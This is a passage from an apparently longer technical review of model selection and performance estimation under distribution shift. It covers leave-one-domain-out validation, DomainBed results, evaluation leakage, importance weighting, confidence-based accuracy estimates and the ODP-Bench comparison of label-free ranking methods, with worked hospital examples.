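Developers need to take the same care when tuning, because choosing the best of five amounts of synthetic data by its average over the four hospitals biases that average upward. *Evaluating Conformal Reliability of Pathway-Level Transcriptomic Signatures Under Cross-Cohort Shift* (2026), a study of deaths from sepsis, shows one way to avoid this. It holds out one of four patient cohorts and, for one type of model, chooses a setting by running leave-one-out again on the other three. A drawback is that the models in this inner round learn from only two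 cohorts.

The method assumes that the available domains and the target all come from one "meta-distribution", as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) explain in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. It is as if someone had picked the five hospitals at random from a single population of hospitals. The differences among A, B, C and D therefore have to resemble the difference between them and E. If the first four hospitals all use one make of scanner and E uses another, holding out each of the four in turn won't show how the models cope with the new scanner.

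The assumption can fail badly on Colored MNIST, an artificial dataset of handwritten digits. The task is to sort the digits into two classes. A digit's colour is a strong clue to its class, but in one of the three domains the clue is reversed. A model that relies on colour does well when either of the other two domains is held out, then fails on the reversed one. In *A principled approach to model validation in domain generalization*, Lyu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) trained twelve kinds of model to be tested on the reversed domain and selected them by their scores on the other two. All twelve were right only about 10% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

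### When the rotation gives a good estimate

Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, combined 103,438 heart recordings from five sources in China, the United States and Europe. Ordinary cross-validation, which mixes the sources before splitting the data, consistently overestimated how well models would do at a new source. Holding out whole sources gave estimates that had almost no bias but varied more. Because that bias is an average across new sources, the estimate for any particular source may still be inaccurate.

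Developers can rarely compare results from held-out sites with results from the real target population, but Berg, Abbott and colleagues (2026) did so in *Generalisable prediction models for outcomes after lumbar spinal stenosis surgery*. They used data from 31,908 Norwegian operations to predict how patients would fare a year after back surgery. They divided the data into five groups, one for each of Norway's four health regions and one for its private hospitals, and held out each group in turn. Then they tested the final models on patients from Sweden and Denmark.

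| | Norway, held-out groups | Sweden | Denmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-statistic (the same measure as AUROC) | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Average error on a 100-point disability scale | 12.4 | 13.3 | 12.3 |

The Norwegian rotation predicted the models' performance in both countries well, but it did not predict the change in their average error. The models overestimated disability by about half a point on average in the Norwegian groups but underestimated it by 1.3 to 1.5 points abroad. This was also a favourable case, because the three registries collect their data in similar, standardised ways. And Berg and colleagues were estimating how well a model would perform, which is easier than deciding which of two similar models is better. Their two kinds of model performed about equally well everywhere, so the study could not test whether the rotation would rank models correctly.

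### DomainBed and the choice between models

Leave-one-domain-out validation has a weaker record for choosing between models. Much of the evidence comes from DomainBed, software that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released for testing domain generalisation methods, which aim to make a model work in domains that supplied no training data. By 2020 researchers had published dozens of these methods, but had compared them on different datasets and often had not explained how they chose the settings. Some may have used test scores to choose them.

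Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 58,000 models to compare 14 methods on seven image benchmarks. They selected each method's settings in three ways. The table shows the average accuracy on the target domains for ordinary training, which pools the available data, and for CORAL, the most accurate of the specialised methods. CORAL trains a network to represent different domains in statistically similar ways.

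| How the settings were chosen | Ordinary training | CORAL |
|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation: held-out cases from the available domains | 66.6% | 67.5% |
| Leave-one-domain-out validation | 63.2% | 65.0% |
| Oracle: labelled cases from the target domain | 68.7% | 69.2% |

The paper became known for finding that carefully tuned ordinary training matched the specialised methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz write that no method beat ordinary training by more than one point. That fits the first and third rows, but in the second CORAL leads by 1.8 points, although they found none of the improvements statistically significant. The finding is now partly out of date. In a later comparison under much the same protocol, SWAD, which averages a network's weights over many training steps, reached 72.9% against 69.6% for ordinary training.

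Comparing the rows is more useful to a developer with no target data. Using target labels to select a model, as the oracle does, adds about two points for ordinary training. The developer can't do this, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say it is not a valid way to benchmark a method. Of the two methods the developer can use, leave-one-domain-out validation, which imitates deployment, did worse. Colored MNIST accounts for more than half of the gap in ordinary training's scores, but without it leave-one-domain-out validation would still trail by about 1.5 points.

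Other researchers have reached a similar view. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025), validation on familiar combinations of image attributes usually selected better models than validation on a combination held out from training. According to *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognising activities from body-worn sensors, most studies in that field use training-domain validation. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) still follows the same DomainBed protocol. Training-domain validation did better on average at choosing settings, but it still fell short of the oracle, so it can't be assumed reliable.

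### Leaks from the stand-in

A held-out domain can stand in for a new hospital only if no information about that domain has reached the model. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, found two ways such information leaks when researchers use DomainBed.

One leak is pre-training. Most methods start from a network already trained to label the photographs in ImageNet, and many of the "unseen" target domains also consist of photographs. Yu and colleagues compared retraining the whole network on the available domains with retraining only its last layer, which makes the network rely more on what it learned from ImageNet. On Office-Home, a benchmark of household objects, retraining only the last layer gave 67.9% accuracy on the target domains, against 65.5% for retraining everything. Much of the apparent generalisation therefore came from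 ImageNet rather than the available domains. Retraining only the last layer generally worked best on the domains that most resembled ImageNet. When the starting network had instead learned from images without labels, accuracy from retraining only the last layer fell to 43.4%, against 57.3% for retraining everything.

The other leak occurs when researchers can see the target scores. They can then pick settings to suit that target, even by accident, for example by narrowing the range they search. On one group of domains, Yu and colleagues found that choosing settings by the target score raised accuracy by 1.26 points. The gain shrank to 0.72 points when the same settings had to serve three targets at once, so they recommend testing each model on several targets.

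The ranking of ten methods shifted when both the pre-training and the number of targets changed. One method rose from seventh to second and another fell from third to eighth, while SWAD stayed first. A developer who relied on the old ranking might have picked the wrong method.

External augmentation creates the same risk. If a generator was trained on public X-ray collections, its training data may include the developer's stand-in or a collection much like it. The augmented model then has an advantage on the stand-in that it may not have in hospital E. Pre-training is not a problem if the pre-training data resemble E's data as closely as they resemble the stand-in, but the developer would need to know about E to check that.

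### A rule tested on 14 new targets

The weak results in DomainBed might only mean that researchers had not yet found the right way to use held-out domains. Lyu and colleagues proposed a rule that combines a model's validation loss with a measure of how differently it represents the available domains. On PACS, a benchmark of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the rule selected better models for seven of the twelve methods, but average accuracy fell by 0.4 points because the drops in accuracy were larger than the gains. On a second benchmark, the rule improved results for eight methods, and average accuracy rose by 0.5 points.

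A further problem is that a researcher can keep adjusting a selection rule until it works on familiar benchmarks. *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (Zaveri, 2026) separated developing a rule from testing it. Zaveri used the same 64 combinations of training settings, such as learning rates and dropout, for each target domain. Ordinary validation picks the combination that scores best on held-out cases from the available domains. Zaveri developed an alternative on two benchmarks covering eight target domains.

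1. Rank the 64 combinations by ordinary validation and keep the best 16.
2. For each of the 16, run leave-one-domain-out validation on the available domains.
3. Take the average of the scores, subtract their standard deviation, and choose the combination with the highest result. The subtraction penalises settings that work well in some domains and badly in others.

Zaveri then applied the rule, without changing it further, to two benchmarks not used to design it. TerraIncognita contains photographs from wildlife cameras at four locations, and SVIRO contains synthetic images of the rear seats of ten car models. Each location or car model served once as the target, which gave 14 tests. Zaveri trained each chosen combination five times and measured balanced accuracy, the average of each class's accuracy.

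| New benchmark | Targets | Mean change from ordinary validation | Wins and losses | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerraIncognita | 4 | +0.44 points | 2 and 2 | −0.66 to +2.73 |
| SVIRO | 10 | −0.25 points | 3 and 7 | −4.27 to +2.55 |
| Both, weighted equally | 14 | +0.097 points | 5 and 9 | −4.27 to +2.73 |

The 95% interval for the overall change runs from −0.685 to +0.960 points, which does not show that the two rules are equivalent. To show equivalence, Zaveri would have needed to set in advance the largest difference too small to matter, then find the whole interval within that margin. For a developer who cares about half a point, the interval includes gains and losses large enough to matter.

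It also does not show that validation on held-out domains fails in general. Fourteen tosses of a fair coin give a split at least as uneven as the five wins and nine losses here about 42% of the time. The sign of the average also depends on the weighting, since a simple average over the 14 targets is −0.05 points. Zaveri tested one rule with one type of network and short training runs. The interval describes variation among the targets in these two benchmarks, not among all the datasets a developer might face.

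The result undermines the argument that a check must be better because it looks more like deployment. In all 14 cases, the frozen rule chose settings with a better leave-one-domain-out score than the settings from ordinary validation, but those settings did better on the target in only five. In 11 of the 14, the sign of the difference changed between training runs.

Zaveri offers several possible explanations without deciding between them. The differences among the available domains may not be the ones that matter for the target. Leave-one-domain-out validation also scores models trained on fewer domains than the final model, so it may favour settings that suit a smaller training set. This could affect augmentation too, because holding out a hospital leaves less training data, and experiments by Wenzel and colleagues and by Wiles and colleagues gave conflicting results on whether scarcer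 data makes augmentation more or less useful.

A third explanation is that a score can rank a set of models well overall and still fail to separate the best ones, as with accuracy on the line. On the development benchmarks, where Zaveri had target scores for all 64 combinations, the leave-one-domain-out average had a rank correlation with target accuracy of 0.98 on one benchmark and 0.67 on the other. Yet the combination it ranked first was on average 2.1 points worse than the best of the 64, while the one ranked first by ordinary validation was 0.9 points worse.

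Zaveri's experiment involved no augmentation, but a developer who uses held-out hospitals to decide how much synthetic data to add makes the same kind of choice, among versions that may differ by a point or two.

### Whether success on one unfamiliar dataset predicts success on another

A developer with data from only one site can't hold out each site in turn, but can test on a public dataset from elsewhere. If augmentation improves performance there, that is useful evidence about the untested population only if a gain on one unfamiliar dataset makes a gain on another more likely.

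DomainBed includes a small test of this for augmentation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained the same network with and without a standard recipe of random crops, flips, colour changes and conversion to grey. The table gives the accuracy on held-out domains, averaged within each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Without augmentation | With augmentation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons, sketches) | 83.2% | 85.5% | +2.3 |
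| TerraIncognita (wildlife cameras) | 41.5% | 46.1% | +4.6 |
| VLCS (four collections of photographs) | 78.6% | 77.5% | −1.1 |
| Office-Home (household objects) | 67.7% | 66.5% | −1.2 |
| DomainNet (six visual styles) | 41.4% | 40.9% | −0.5 |

The average change is +0.8 points, but augmentation lowered accuracy on three of the five benchmarks. A developer who used PACS as the stand-in would have adopted the recipe, and one who used Office-Home would have rejected it, although both benchmarks involve changes of visual style. The gain on TerraIncognita could be chance, since it is about one and a half times its standard error, while the changes on PACS and Office-Home are more than three times theirs. The network had already learned from augmented images in pre-training, which may have reduced the benefit of further augmentation.

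Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) studied the question for language models in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*. The task was natural language inference, in which a model judges whether one sentence implies another. They fine-tuned models from two families, OPT and OLMo2, on a few dozen examples from one dataset, and during training they repeatedly tested the models on that dataset and seven others.

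Scores on any two of the other datasets tend to rise together simply because the model is getting better at the task. Boglioni and colleagues used partial correlation to remove this effect.

1. For each unfamiliar dataset, fit a curve that predicts the model's score there from its score on the familiar dataset at the same moment in training.
2. Subtract the predicted score from the actual one. What remains, the residual, is how much better or worse the model did than its familiar score would suggest.
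3. Calculate the correlation between the residuals for one unfamiliar dataset and those for another.

Suppose a model with 80% accuracy on the familiar dataset usually scores 65% on dataset 1 and 60% on dataset 2. At one point in training, it scores 68% and 57%, so its residuals are +3 and −3. If the residuals often have opposite signs, the partial correlation is negative, and an unexpectedly good result on dataset 1 is a bad sign for dataset 2. The partial correlation is the right quantity for a developer who already has the score on the familiar dataset, because it measures what information the stand-in adds.

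Boglioni and colleagues found no consistent pattern. The same two datasets could have a strong positive partial correlation for one model and a negative one for another. The correlations were no stronger in larger models and did not clearly depend on which dataset the models had trained on.

In the raw scores, the choice of stand-in can change which model appears to generalise better. After training on the same dataset, the largest OPT model scored 76.8% on a set of science questions, and the largest OLMo2 model scored 60.7%. On a set of sentence pairs with nearly the same words but often different meanings, OPT scored 49.7%, no better than guessing, and OLMo2 scored 69.6%.

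The study covers one task and models of up to 32 billion parameters, all older than today's leading systems. Boglioni and colleagues could not rule out that some models were pre-trained on the test datasets. They also compared points within a training run, where much of the variation may be noise, which would weaken any real correlation. Two models trained on different data could differ more systematically. The results are a good reason not to rely on a single stand-in, but they don't show that stand-ins in general are uninformative.

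### When a stand-in is informative

The stand-in must differ from the developer's data in the same way as the target does. If the developer knows that hospital E uses a different scanner, a small labelled dataset from another hospital with that scanner is likely to be more useful than a large one from a hospital with the scanner in the developer's data. The labels must also mean the same thing in both places. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) warn in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* that data chosen merely for convenience give limited and often misleading information about performance. The developer also has to keep the stand-in out of the generator, the pre-training and the tuning, which is harder to guarantee with a public dataset than with a hospital's own records.

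Variety among the available sites helps but doesn't guarantee that they cover the target population. *REVELIO* (2025) describes a model that estimates a person's mental workload during activities such as video games and driving. When the researchers trained it on every activity except driving, its AUROC on driving was 0.41, worse than guessing. Combining several activities significantly beat the best single one in only one of eight comparisons.

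*Rethinking external validation for the target population* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues, 2026) used records from five Dutch hospitals to predict deaths after heart-valve replacement, holding out each hospital in turn. At four of them, the model did worse than in-distribution validation had suggested. At three of those four, the gap shrank or vanished once the researchers weighted the patients to resemble those in the other hospitals, but at Hospital 5 much of it persisted. Doctors at Hospital 5 also reached the heart through the leg less often, in 56% of cases compared with 80% to 95% elsewhere. A developer with data from only the other four hospitals would probably have attributed any shortfall to the mix of patients and had little warning of a site like Hospital 5.

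This is why the number of sites matters more than the number of patients. Suppose that the effect of augmentation on the error rate varies between hospitals with a standard deviation τ, and that a developer tests K hospitals with n patients each. If the hospitals are independent random picks, the standard error of the average effect is approximately

√(τ²/K + σ²/(K × n)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the effect on a single patient. More patients shrink only the second term. If τ is 3 percentage points and the two models disagree on 10% of patients, so that σ is about 32 points, the results are as follows.

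| Hospitals | Patients in each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,000 | 1.6 points |
| 4 | 100,000 | 1.5 points |
| 16 | 250 | 0.9 points |

Increasing the number of patients a hundredfold barely changes the error, while spreading the original 4,000 patients over 16 hospitals nearly halves it. This is consistent with a learning-theory bound in the survey *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021) on the error in estimating a model's average loss over all possible domains. The bound generally gets worse if the same number of cases comes from one domain instead of many. *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (2026) shows that each domain still needs some minimum number of cases, which limits how widely they can be spread.

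The size of a site also doesn't show how typical it is. *Dual Model Deep Learning for Alzheimer Prognostication* (2025) held out each of eight research centres in turn. One part of the model predicted a feature of each patient's decline, and the share of the variation it explained ranged from 3% at one centre to 62% at another. This share was unrelated to the number of patients at the centre. Another part, which predicted survival, was accurate at all eight centres, so sites that are interchangeable for one prediction may not be for another.

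Even an exact average would not show whether augmentation helps hospital E. If augmentation lowers the error rate by 2 points on average and τ is 3 points, it raises the error rate in about one hospital in four, assuming that the effects are normally distributed. Gains at all four hospitals are also weaker evidence than the record of the eight medical targets. By the same calculation, they would occur about 6% of the time even if augmentation did harm in half of all hospitals. A developer would need to see gains at all of 59 randomly chosen hospitals to be 95% confident that augmentation does harm in fewer than one in twenty. Some medical datasets have enough sites for this. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* cites a heart failure study that held out each of 225 English general practices in turn. A developer who turned to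 augmentation for lack of data is unlikely to have so many.

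## Estimating performance from unlabelled target data

A developer who can't collect labelled data from many sites may still be able to get unlabelled records from the target site. Hospital E can often supply scans or blood results long before anyone has established the diagnoses. The impossibility theorems show that no method can use such inputs to estimate performance reliably under every kind of shift, so each method has to assume something about how P and Q differ.

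### Reweighting labelled cases from P

The oldest approach keeps the developer's own labelled cases and changes how much each one counts.

1. The expected loss on Q is a sum over all possible cases: L_Q(θ) = Σ Q(z) × ℓ(θ; z).
2. Multiplying and dividing each term by P(z) leaves the sum unchanged: L_Q(θ) = Σ P(z) × [Q(z)/P(z)] × ℓ(θ; z).
3. The result is an average over P in which an importance weight, w = Q(z)/P(z), multiplies each loss. With n held-out labelled cases from P,

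L_Q(θ) ≈ (1/n) × [w₁ × ℓ(θ; z₁) + … + wₙ × ℓ(θ; zₙ)].

A case z includes its label, which the developer can't see in Q, so calculating w requires an assumption. Under covariate shift, p(y | x) is the same in both populations and cancels, which leaves w = q(x)/p(x). Under label shift, p(x | y) cancels instead, and w = q(y)/p(y). Importance-weighted cross-validation applies these weights to the held-out cases in each round of ordinary cross-validation.

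*Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2019) estimates the weights for covariate shift by training a classifier to tell P's inputs from Q's. If the two samples are the same size and the classifier gives a case an 80% chance of coming from Q, its weight is 80/20 = 4.

For label shift, the developer needs to know how common each label is in Q, and can work it out from the model's predictions. Suppose the model flags 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones in P, and 26% of the unlabelled patients in Q. If r is the share of ill patients in Q, then 0.9r + 0.1(1 − r) = 0.26, so r is 20%. If only 2% of patients in P are ill, each ill patient in P gets a weight of 0.2/0.02 = 10, and each healthy one 0.8/0.98 ≈ 0.82.

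The derivation divides by P(z), so every kind of case that occurs in Q must also occur in P, a requirement called overlap. Suppose 5% of hospital E's patients are children and the developer has no data on children. Reweighting cannot add children to the sample, so the estimate leaves them out. The true error rate could be up to five percentage points higher than the estimate, and the developer could not tell from the calculation.

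Large weights also make the estimate noisy. In the earlier example of a specialist hospital (P) and a general practice (Q), advanced cases make up 90% of P and 30% of Q, so each has a weight of 1/3. Early cases make up 10% of P and 70% of Q, so each has a weight of 7. A rule of thumb for the effective sample size is to divide the number of cases by the average squared weight, which here is 0.9 × (1/3)² + 0.1 × 7² = 5. By that rule, 1,000 held-out hospital patients are equivalent to about 200 labelled patients from the general practice. The standard error of the base model's estimated error rate is about 3.1 points with the 1,000 hospital patients, compared with 1.2 points with 1,000 labelled patients from Q.

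The noise is also lopsided. Suppose one patient in 1,000 in P is of a type that makes up a tenth of Q, so each has a weight of 100. A random sample of 500 from P contains no such patient about 61% of the time, and the estimate then leaves out a tenth of the target population. A sample with one or more of these patients gives the type at least double its share of Q. *Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection* (2018) reports that, when sample selection was biased, this skew made the weighted validation score favour too much regularisation on most datasets. Augmentation often acts as a regulariser, so the same bias might favour adding too much synthetic data.

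You et al. reduce the noise in two ways. First, they compute the weights from the features that a trained network extracts. P and Q usually differ less in these features than in the raw inputs, so the weights vary less. Second, because the true weights average exactly 1 over P, they correct the estimate when the sample's weights average more or less than 1. In the two-group example, this correction would cut the variance by about 17%.

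Weighting by features requires covariate shift to hold for the features as well as the inputs. If a network's features don't distinguish early from advanced disease, every patient gets a weight of 1 and the base model's estimated error is again 11.0%, its error on P. The base and augmented models also extract different features, so the developer would score them with different weights.

### Where reweighting picks the wrong model

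In the two-group example, reweighting the hospital's own data with the right weights gives error rates of 17.0% and 19.2% for the general practice. These are the true rates if each group is the same in both places.

Now suppose that early cases in the general practice are milder than those in the hospital, and that neither model was trained on many like them. The base model's error rate on early cases is 20% in the hospital and 30% in the general practice, while the augmented model's is 24% in the hospital and 22% in the general practice.

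| | Base model | Augmented model |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted error on P | 11.0% | 9.6% |
| Reweighted estimate for Q | 17.0% | 19.2% |
| True error on Q, groups unchanged | 17.0% | 19.2% |
| True error on Q, early cases milder | 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 30% = 24.0% | 0.3 × 8% + 0.7 × 22% = 17.8% |

The reweighted estimate stays the same because it uses only the hospital's labels and the proportions in Q. It still ranks the base model higher, although that model is now worse by 6.2 points. The unweighted score on P ranks the better model higher, but only by luck.

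If the hospital had recorded severity in more detail, the developer could have weighted by it and perhaps avoided the mistake. But finer weights are larger and less certain, and a specialist hospital may have almost no mild cases to weight up. Unlabelled records can show that the early cases in Q look different, but not how often either model is wrong about them.

### When P's own labels are incomplete

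Clinical records often lack the right answer even in P. A hospital knows whether a patient's troponin, a sign of heart damage, was high only if a doctor ordered the test, and doctors don't choose patients for tests at random. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, deal with this problem and covariate shift together. A labelled case gets the weight

w = [q(x)/p(x)] × [1/π(x)],

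where π(x) is the probability that doctors in P recorded the outcome for a patient like x. If a type of patient is three times as common in Q and doctors tested half of them in P, each tested patient gets a weight of 6.

To avoid relying on large weights alone, Ulichney and Coston train a second model to predict the first model's loss from a patient's characteristics, and average its predictions over the unlabelled target patients. They then use the weighted labelled cases to correct that average. The remaining bias depends on the product of the errors in the loss predictions and the weights, so it is small when both errors are modest.

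They tested the estimator on the eICU database, which has records of more than 200,000 intensive-care admissions in the United States. They trained a model at one hospital with a typical mix of patients and estimated its error at three others whose patients differed in age, race and ethnicity. In the first experiment, they simulated the outcomes so they knew the true error, and made outcomes less likely to be recorded for older patients, who were at higher risk. Their estimator had the least bias at all three hospitals. A method that corrected only for covariate shift grew more biased as outcomes were recorded more selectively, and one that corrected only for selective recording was biased wherever the patients differed.

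The advantage in total error, which includes noise as well as bias, was smaller. The covariate-shift method did about as well at one hospital, and the selective-recording method did about as well at another. At the third, the uncertainty was too large to tell which method was best.

A second experiment used real laboratory results. The estimates again differed between methods, sometimes substantially, but there was no way to tell which was right because the untested patients had no results. Ulichney and Coston also ran simulations that violated their own assumptions, and these are more informative. Every estimator became increasingly biased when an unrecorded factor influenced both who got tested and who was ill, or when p(y | x) differed between P and Q. They state that neither assumption can be tested directly from the observable data.

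The method accepts any fixed model, so a developer could apply it to a base and an augmented model and compare the results. Ulichney and Coston evaluated one model at a time and didn't test whether their estimates would rank two similar models correctly.

### Reading accuracy from confidence

Many classifiers output a probability for each possible answer, and the highest of these is the model's confidence. The simplest way to estimate accuracy without target labels is to average the confidence over the target cases. An average confidence of 76% gives an estimated accuracy of 76%. This works only if the model's probabilities are well calibrated on Q, which they often aren't. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) reports that such estimates tend to be too high under shift, and that the size of the error is closely related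 to how much the detector's mix of answers has changed.

Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence, which uses labels from P to correct for over- or underconfidence.

1. Find the model's confidence on each held-out labelled case from P, and its error rate on those cases.
2. Choose a threshold such that the share of cases below it equals the error rate.
3. Report the share of unlabelled target cases below the same threshold as the estimated error rate on Q.

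Suppose a model is wrong on two of ten held-out cases, and its confidences on the ten are 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.88, 0.83, 0.78, 0.71, 0.64 and 0.55. A threshold of 0.70 works because two cases fall below it, matching the number of errors. These needn't be the two cases the model got wrong. On ten target cases, the confidences are 0.98, 0.94, 0.90, 0.85, 0.79, 0.73, 0.68, 0.62, 0.57 and 0.51. Four are below 0.70, so the estimated error rate is 40%. Estimating it from average confidence instead would give about 24%.

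In the paper's experiments, this method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones. But the threshold from P may not be right for Q. A model that relies on a spurious correlation can be confidently wrong about the target patients for whom the correlation fails, and the method will count those predictions as correct.

### How augmentation can distort the comparison

A developer might apply the method to both the base model and the augmented model and keep the one with the lower estimate. If augmentation made the model less confident on every case by the same amount, the threshold would fall by that amount and the estimate wouldn't change. The comparison goes wrong when augmentation changes confidence differently on P and on Q.

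Suppose both models are wrong on 20% of cases in P and 30% in Q, and the method estimates the base model's error on Q correctly. The developer's synthetic images imitate the look of images from hospital E's scanner. After training on them, the augmented model is more confident about real images from that scanner, but no more accurate. If only 20% of target cases now fall below the augmented model's threshold, the method estimates its error on Q at 20%, a ten-point improvement over the base model, when its true error is still 30%.

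The bias can also go the other way. Mixup blends the labels of training examples as well as the inputs, which trains a model to give less extreme probabilities. If the model's confidence drops more on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones, the method will make mixup look harmful even where it has improved accuracy.

The share of target cases on which the two models disagree is an easy check on an estimated gain, because their error rates can't differ by more than that share. If the models disagree on 6% of target cases, an estimated gain of ten percentage points must be wrong. An estimated gain of three points would pass the check, but the true change could still be a loss.

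Neighbourhood invariance, another score, measures how often a model's answer stays the same when each target image is transformed slightly. Augmenting the training data with similar transformations raises this score whether or not it makes the model more accurate.

### Agreement on the line

Two models' agreement is the share of cases on which they give the same answer. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) measured agreement among hundreds of neural networks on P and on more than 20 shifted datasets. They applied the probit transform and plotted agreement on Q against agreement on P, as Miller and colleagues had done for accuracy. When accuracy fell on a straight line, agreement did too, and the two lines were nearly the same.

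| Target data | Slope, accuracy | Slope, agreement | R², accuracy | R², agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First re-creation of CIFAR-10 | 0.842 | 0.857 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Second re-creation of CIFAR-10 | 0.768 | 0.839 | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | 0.952 | 0.954 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.700 | 0.411 | 0.738 | 0.424 |
| Camelyon17 (tumour images) | 0.373 | 0.381 | 0.263 | 0.226 |

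To use this to predict a model's accuracy on Q, the developer trains a set of networks, fits a line to their agreement on P and Q, and checks that it fits well. The developer then takes the model's accuracy on P and reads its accuracy on Q off the same line. For a network that scores 95% on CIFAR-10, the agreement line for the first re-creation gives 88.6% and the accuracy line gives 87.9%. The lines differ more for the second re-creation, where the agreement line gives 87.6% and the accuracy line gives 83.6%. Across the datasets where the lines held, Baek and colleagues report an average error of two points or less.

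Developers can check without labels how well the agreement line fits, and a bad fit is a warning that accuracy on P may be a poor guide to accuracy on the target data. On Camelyon17, for example, the agreement line fits badly and accuracy on P is a poor guide to accuracy at the new hospital. The agreement and accuracy lines matched only for neural networks, not for older types of model such as random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers.

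A line, however, adds little to a decision about augmentation. In its simplest form, the method applies one rising line to every model, so it always ranks models in the same order as their scores on P. Developers therefore can't use it to detect that an augmented model gains on P but loses on Q, or that an augmentation lifts a model above the line, as pre-training on other data sometimes does.

### Ten methods on 29 datasets

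*Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two tasks that papers in this field often treat together: estimating how one model will perform on many datasets, and ranking many models on a single unlabelled dataset. A method can succeed at the first task just by predicting lower accuracy on blurred photographs than on clear ones. A developer choosing between a base model and one trained with augmentation needs a method that succeeds at the second.

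The largest test of ranking is *ODP-Bench*, by Yu, Li and colleagues (2025). They used ten label-free methods to score 1,444 trained models on 29 shifted datasets. They then compared each method's ranking of the models with their true ranking, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse order. They counted a method as effective on a dataset if the correlation was above 0.7.

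The table lists three of the stronger methods. The third, confidence optimal transport with thresholding, measures how far the model's predicted probabilities on Q are from the mix of labels in P.

| Dataset and shift | Thresholded confidence | Agreement | Optimal transport | Effective methods, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, artificial corruption | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100-C, artificial corruption | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 9 |
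| NICO++, new backgrounds | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 9 |
| PACS, new visual styles | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 5 |
| FMoW, satellite images from later years | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 4 |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 0.67 | 2 |
| iWildCam, new camera locations | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0 |
| TerraIncognita, new camera locations | 0.37 | 0.42 | −0.06 | 0 |
| Waterbirds, worst-served group | 0.22 | 0.47 | −0.88 | 1 |
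| CelebA, worst-served group | 0.39 | 0.16 | −0.83 | 0 |
| CheXpert, worst-served group | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.85 | 1 |

Yu, Li and colleagues conclude that current methods do well on artificial corruptions, the shifts that earlier papers used most, and generally fail on natural ones. Their results include exceptions to both. Only four methods were effective on one larger set of corrupted photographs and only two on another, though the researchers used only the most severe corruption for these sets. Some natural shifts, such as the new backgrounds in NICO++, were easy. The best methods also did better than the overall conclusion suggests, with agreement effective on 20 of the 29 datasets and thresholded confidence on 19. One method, meta-distribution energy, ranked models backwards on 23 datasets, including the easiest ones, which lowers the averages across methods.

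The failures matter more to a hospital than their number suggests, because Camelyon17 and CheXpert are two of the medical datasets. A developer couldn't have avoided them by picking a different method in advance. The best method on Camelyon17, an unthresholded version of optimal transport, had a correlation of 0.80 there but −0.79 on CheXpert. The dispersion score worked on both but had a correlation of −0.85 on a set of online comments.

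Waterbirds, CelebA and CheXpert all involve subpopulation shift with a strong spurious correlation. In CelebA, a collection of portraits, most blond people in the training data are women. Models learn to use sex as a clue to hair colour and then classify blond men as not blond, with high confidence. A model that relies more on this clue can be both more confident and wrong more often, so a score based on confidence may rank it too high.

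These three tests are harsher than most deployments. Yu, Li and colleagues used only the worst-served group as the target, which for CheXpert means ill women, so every target case has the same label. Optimal transport assumes that the mix of labels hardly changes, and they acknowledge that this assumption is partly why it fails. But a single label can't be the whole explanation, because when they tested five other methods on one category of PACS at a time, with no strong spurious correlation, the average correlation was between 0.64 and 0.79 in every category.

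Deng and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about one of the ten methods, the nuclear norm. It summarises how confident a model's answers are and how evenly they are spread over the classes, on the theory that a model which gives nearly every case the same label has probably failed. They found it the most robust of twelve measures on both of their tasks, but in ODP-Bench it was effective on only seven of the 29 datasets. The difference may arise because ODP-Bench includes more of the difficult natural and subpopulation shifts. Deng and colleagues say that measures of this kind may work poorly when some classes are much rarer than others, as is usual in disease screening.

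A high correlation across many models is little help in comparing two similar ones. On one pair of target backgrounds in NICO++, thresholded confidence had a correlation of 0.95 over all the models but only 0.46 among the ten it ranked highest. As with accuracy on the line, separating good models from bad ones is easier than ranking the good ones, and a developer deciding whether to use augmentation is usually comparing two good models.

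In a small ODP-Bench experiment on PACS, Yu, Li and colleagues also ranked one pool of models trained in the ordinary way and another trained with mixup. From the ordinary pool to the mixup pool, the correlation rose from 0.50 to 0.80 for unthresholded optimal transport and fell from 0.91 to 0.85 for agreement. Augmentation can therefore change how well a score works, and on average it helped slightly here. But every model in a pool had the same kind of training, so the experiment doesn't show whether any score can fairly compare a mixup model with an ordinary one.

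### Choosing among adapted models

Researchers in unsupervised domain adaptation have faced the same problem for years. They retrain a model using unlabelled data from Q and must choose each method's settings without target labels. Choosing these settings resembles deciding how much synthetic data to add, because in both cases the candidates are versions of one model that may behave quite differently on Q.

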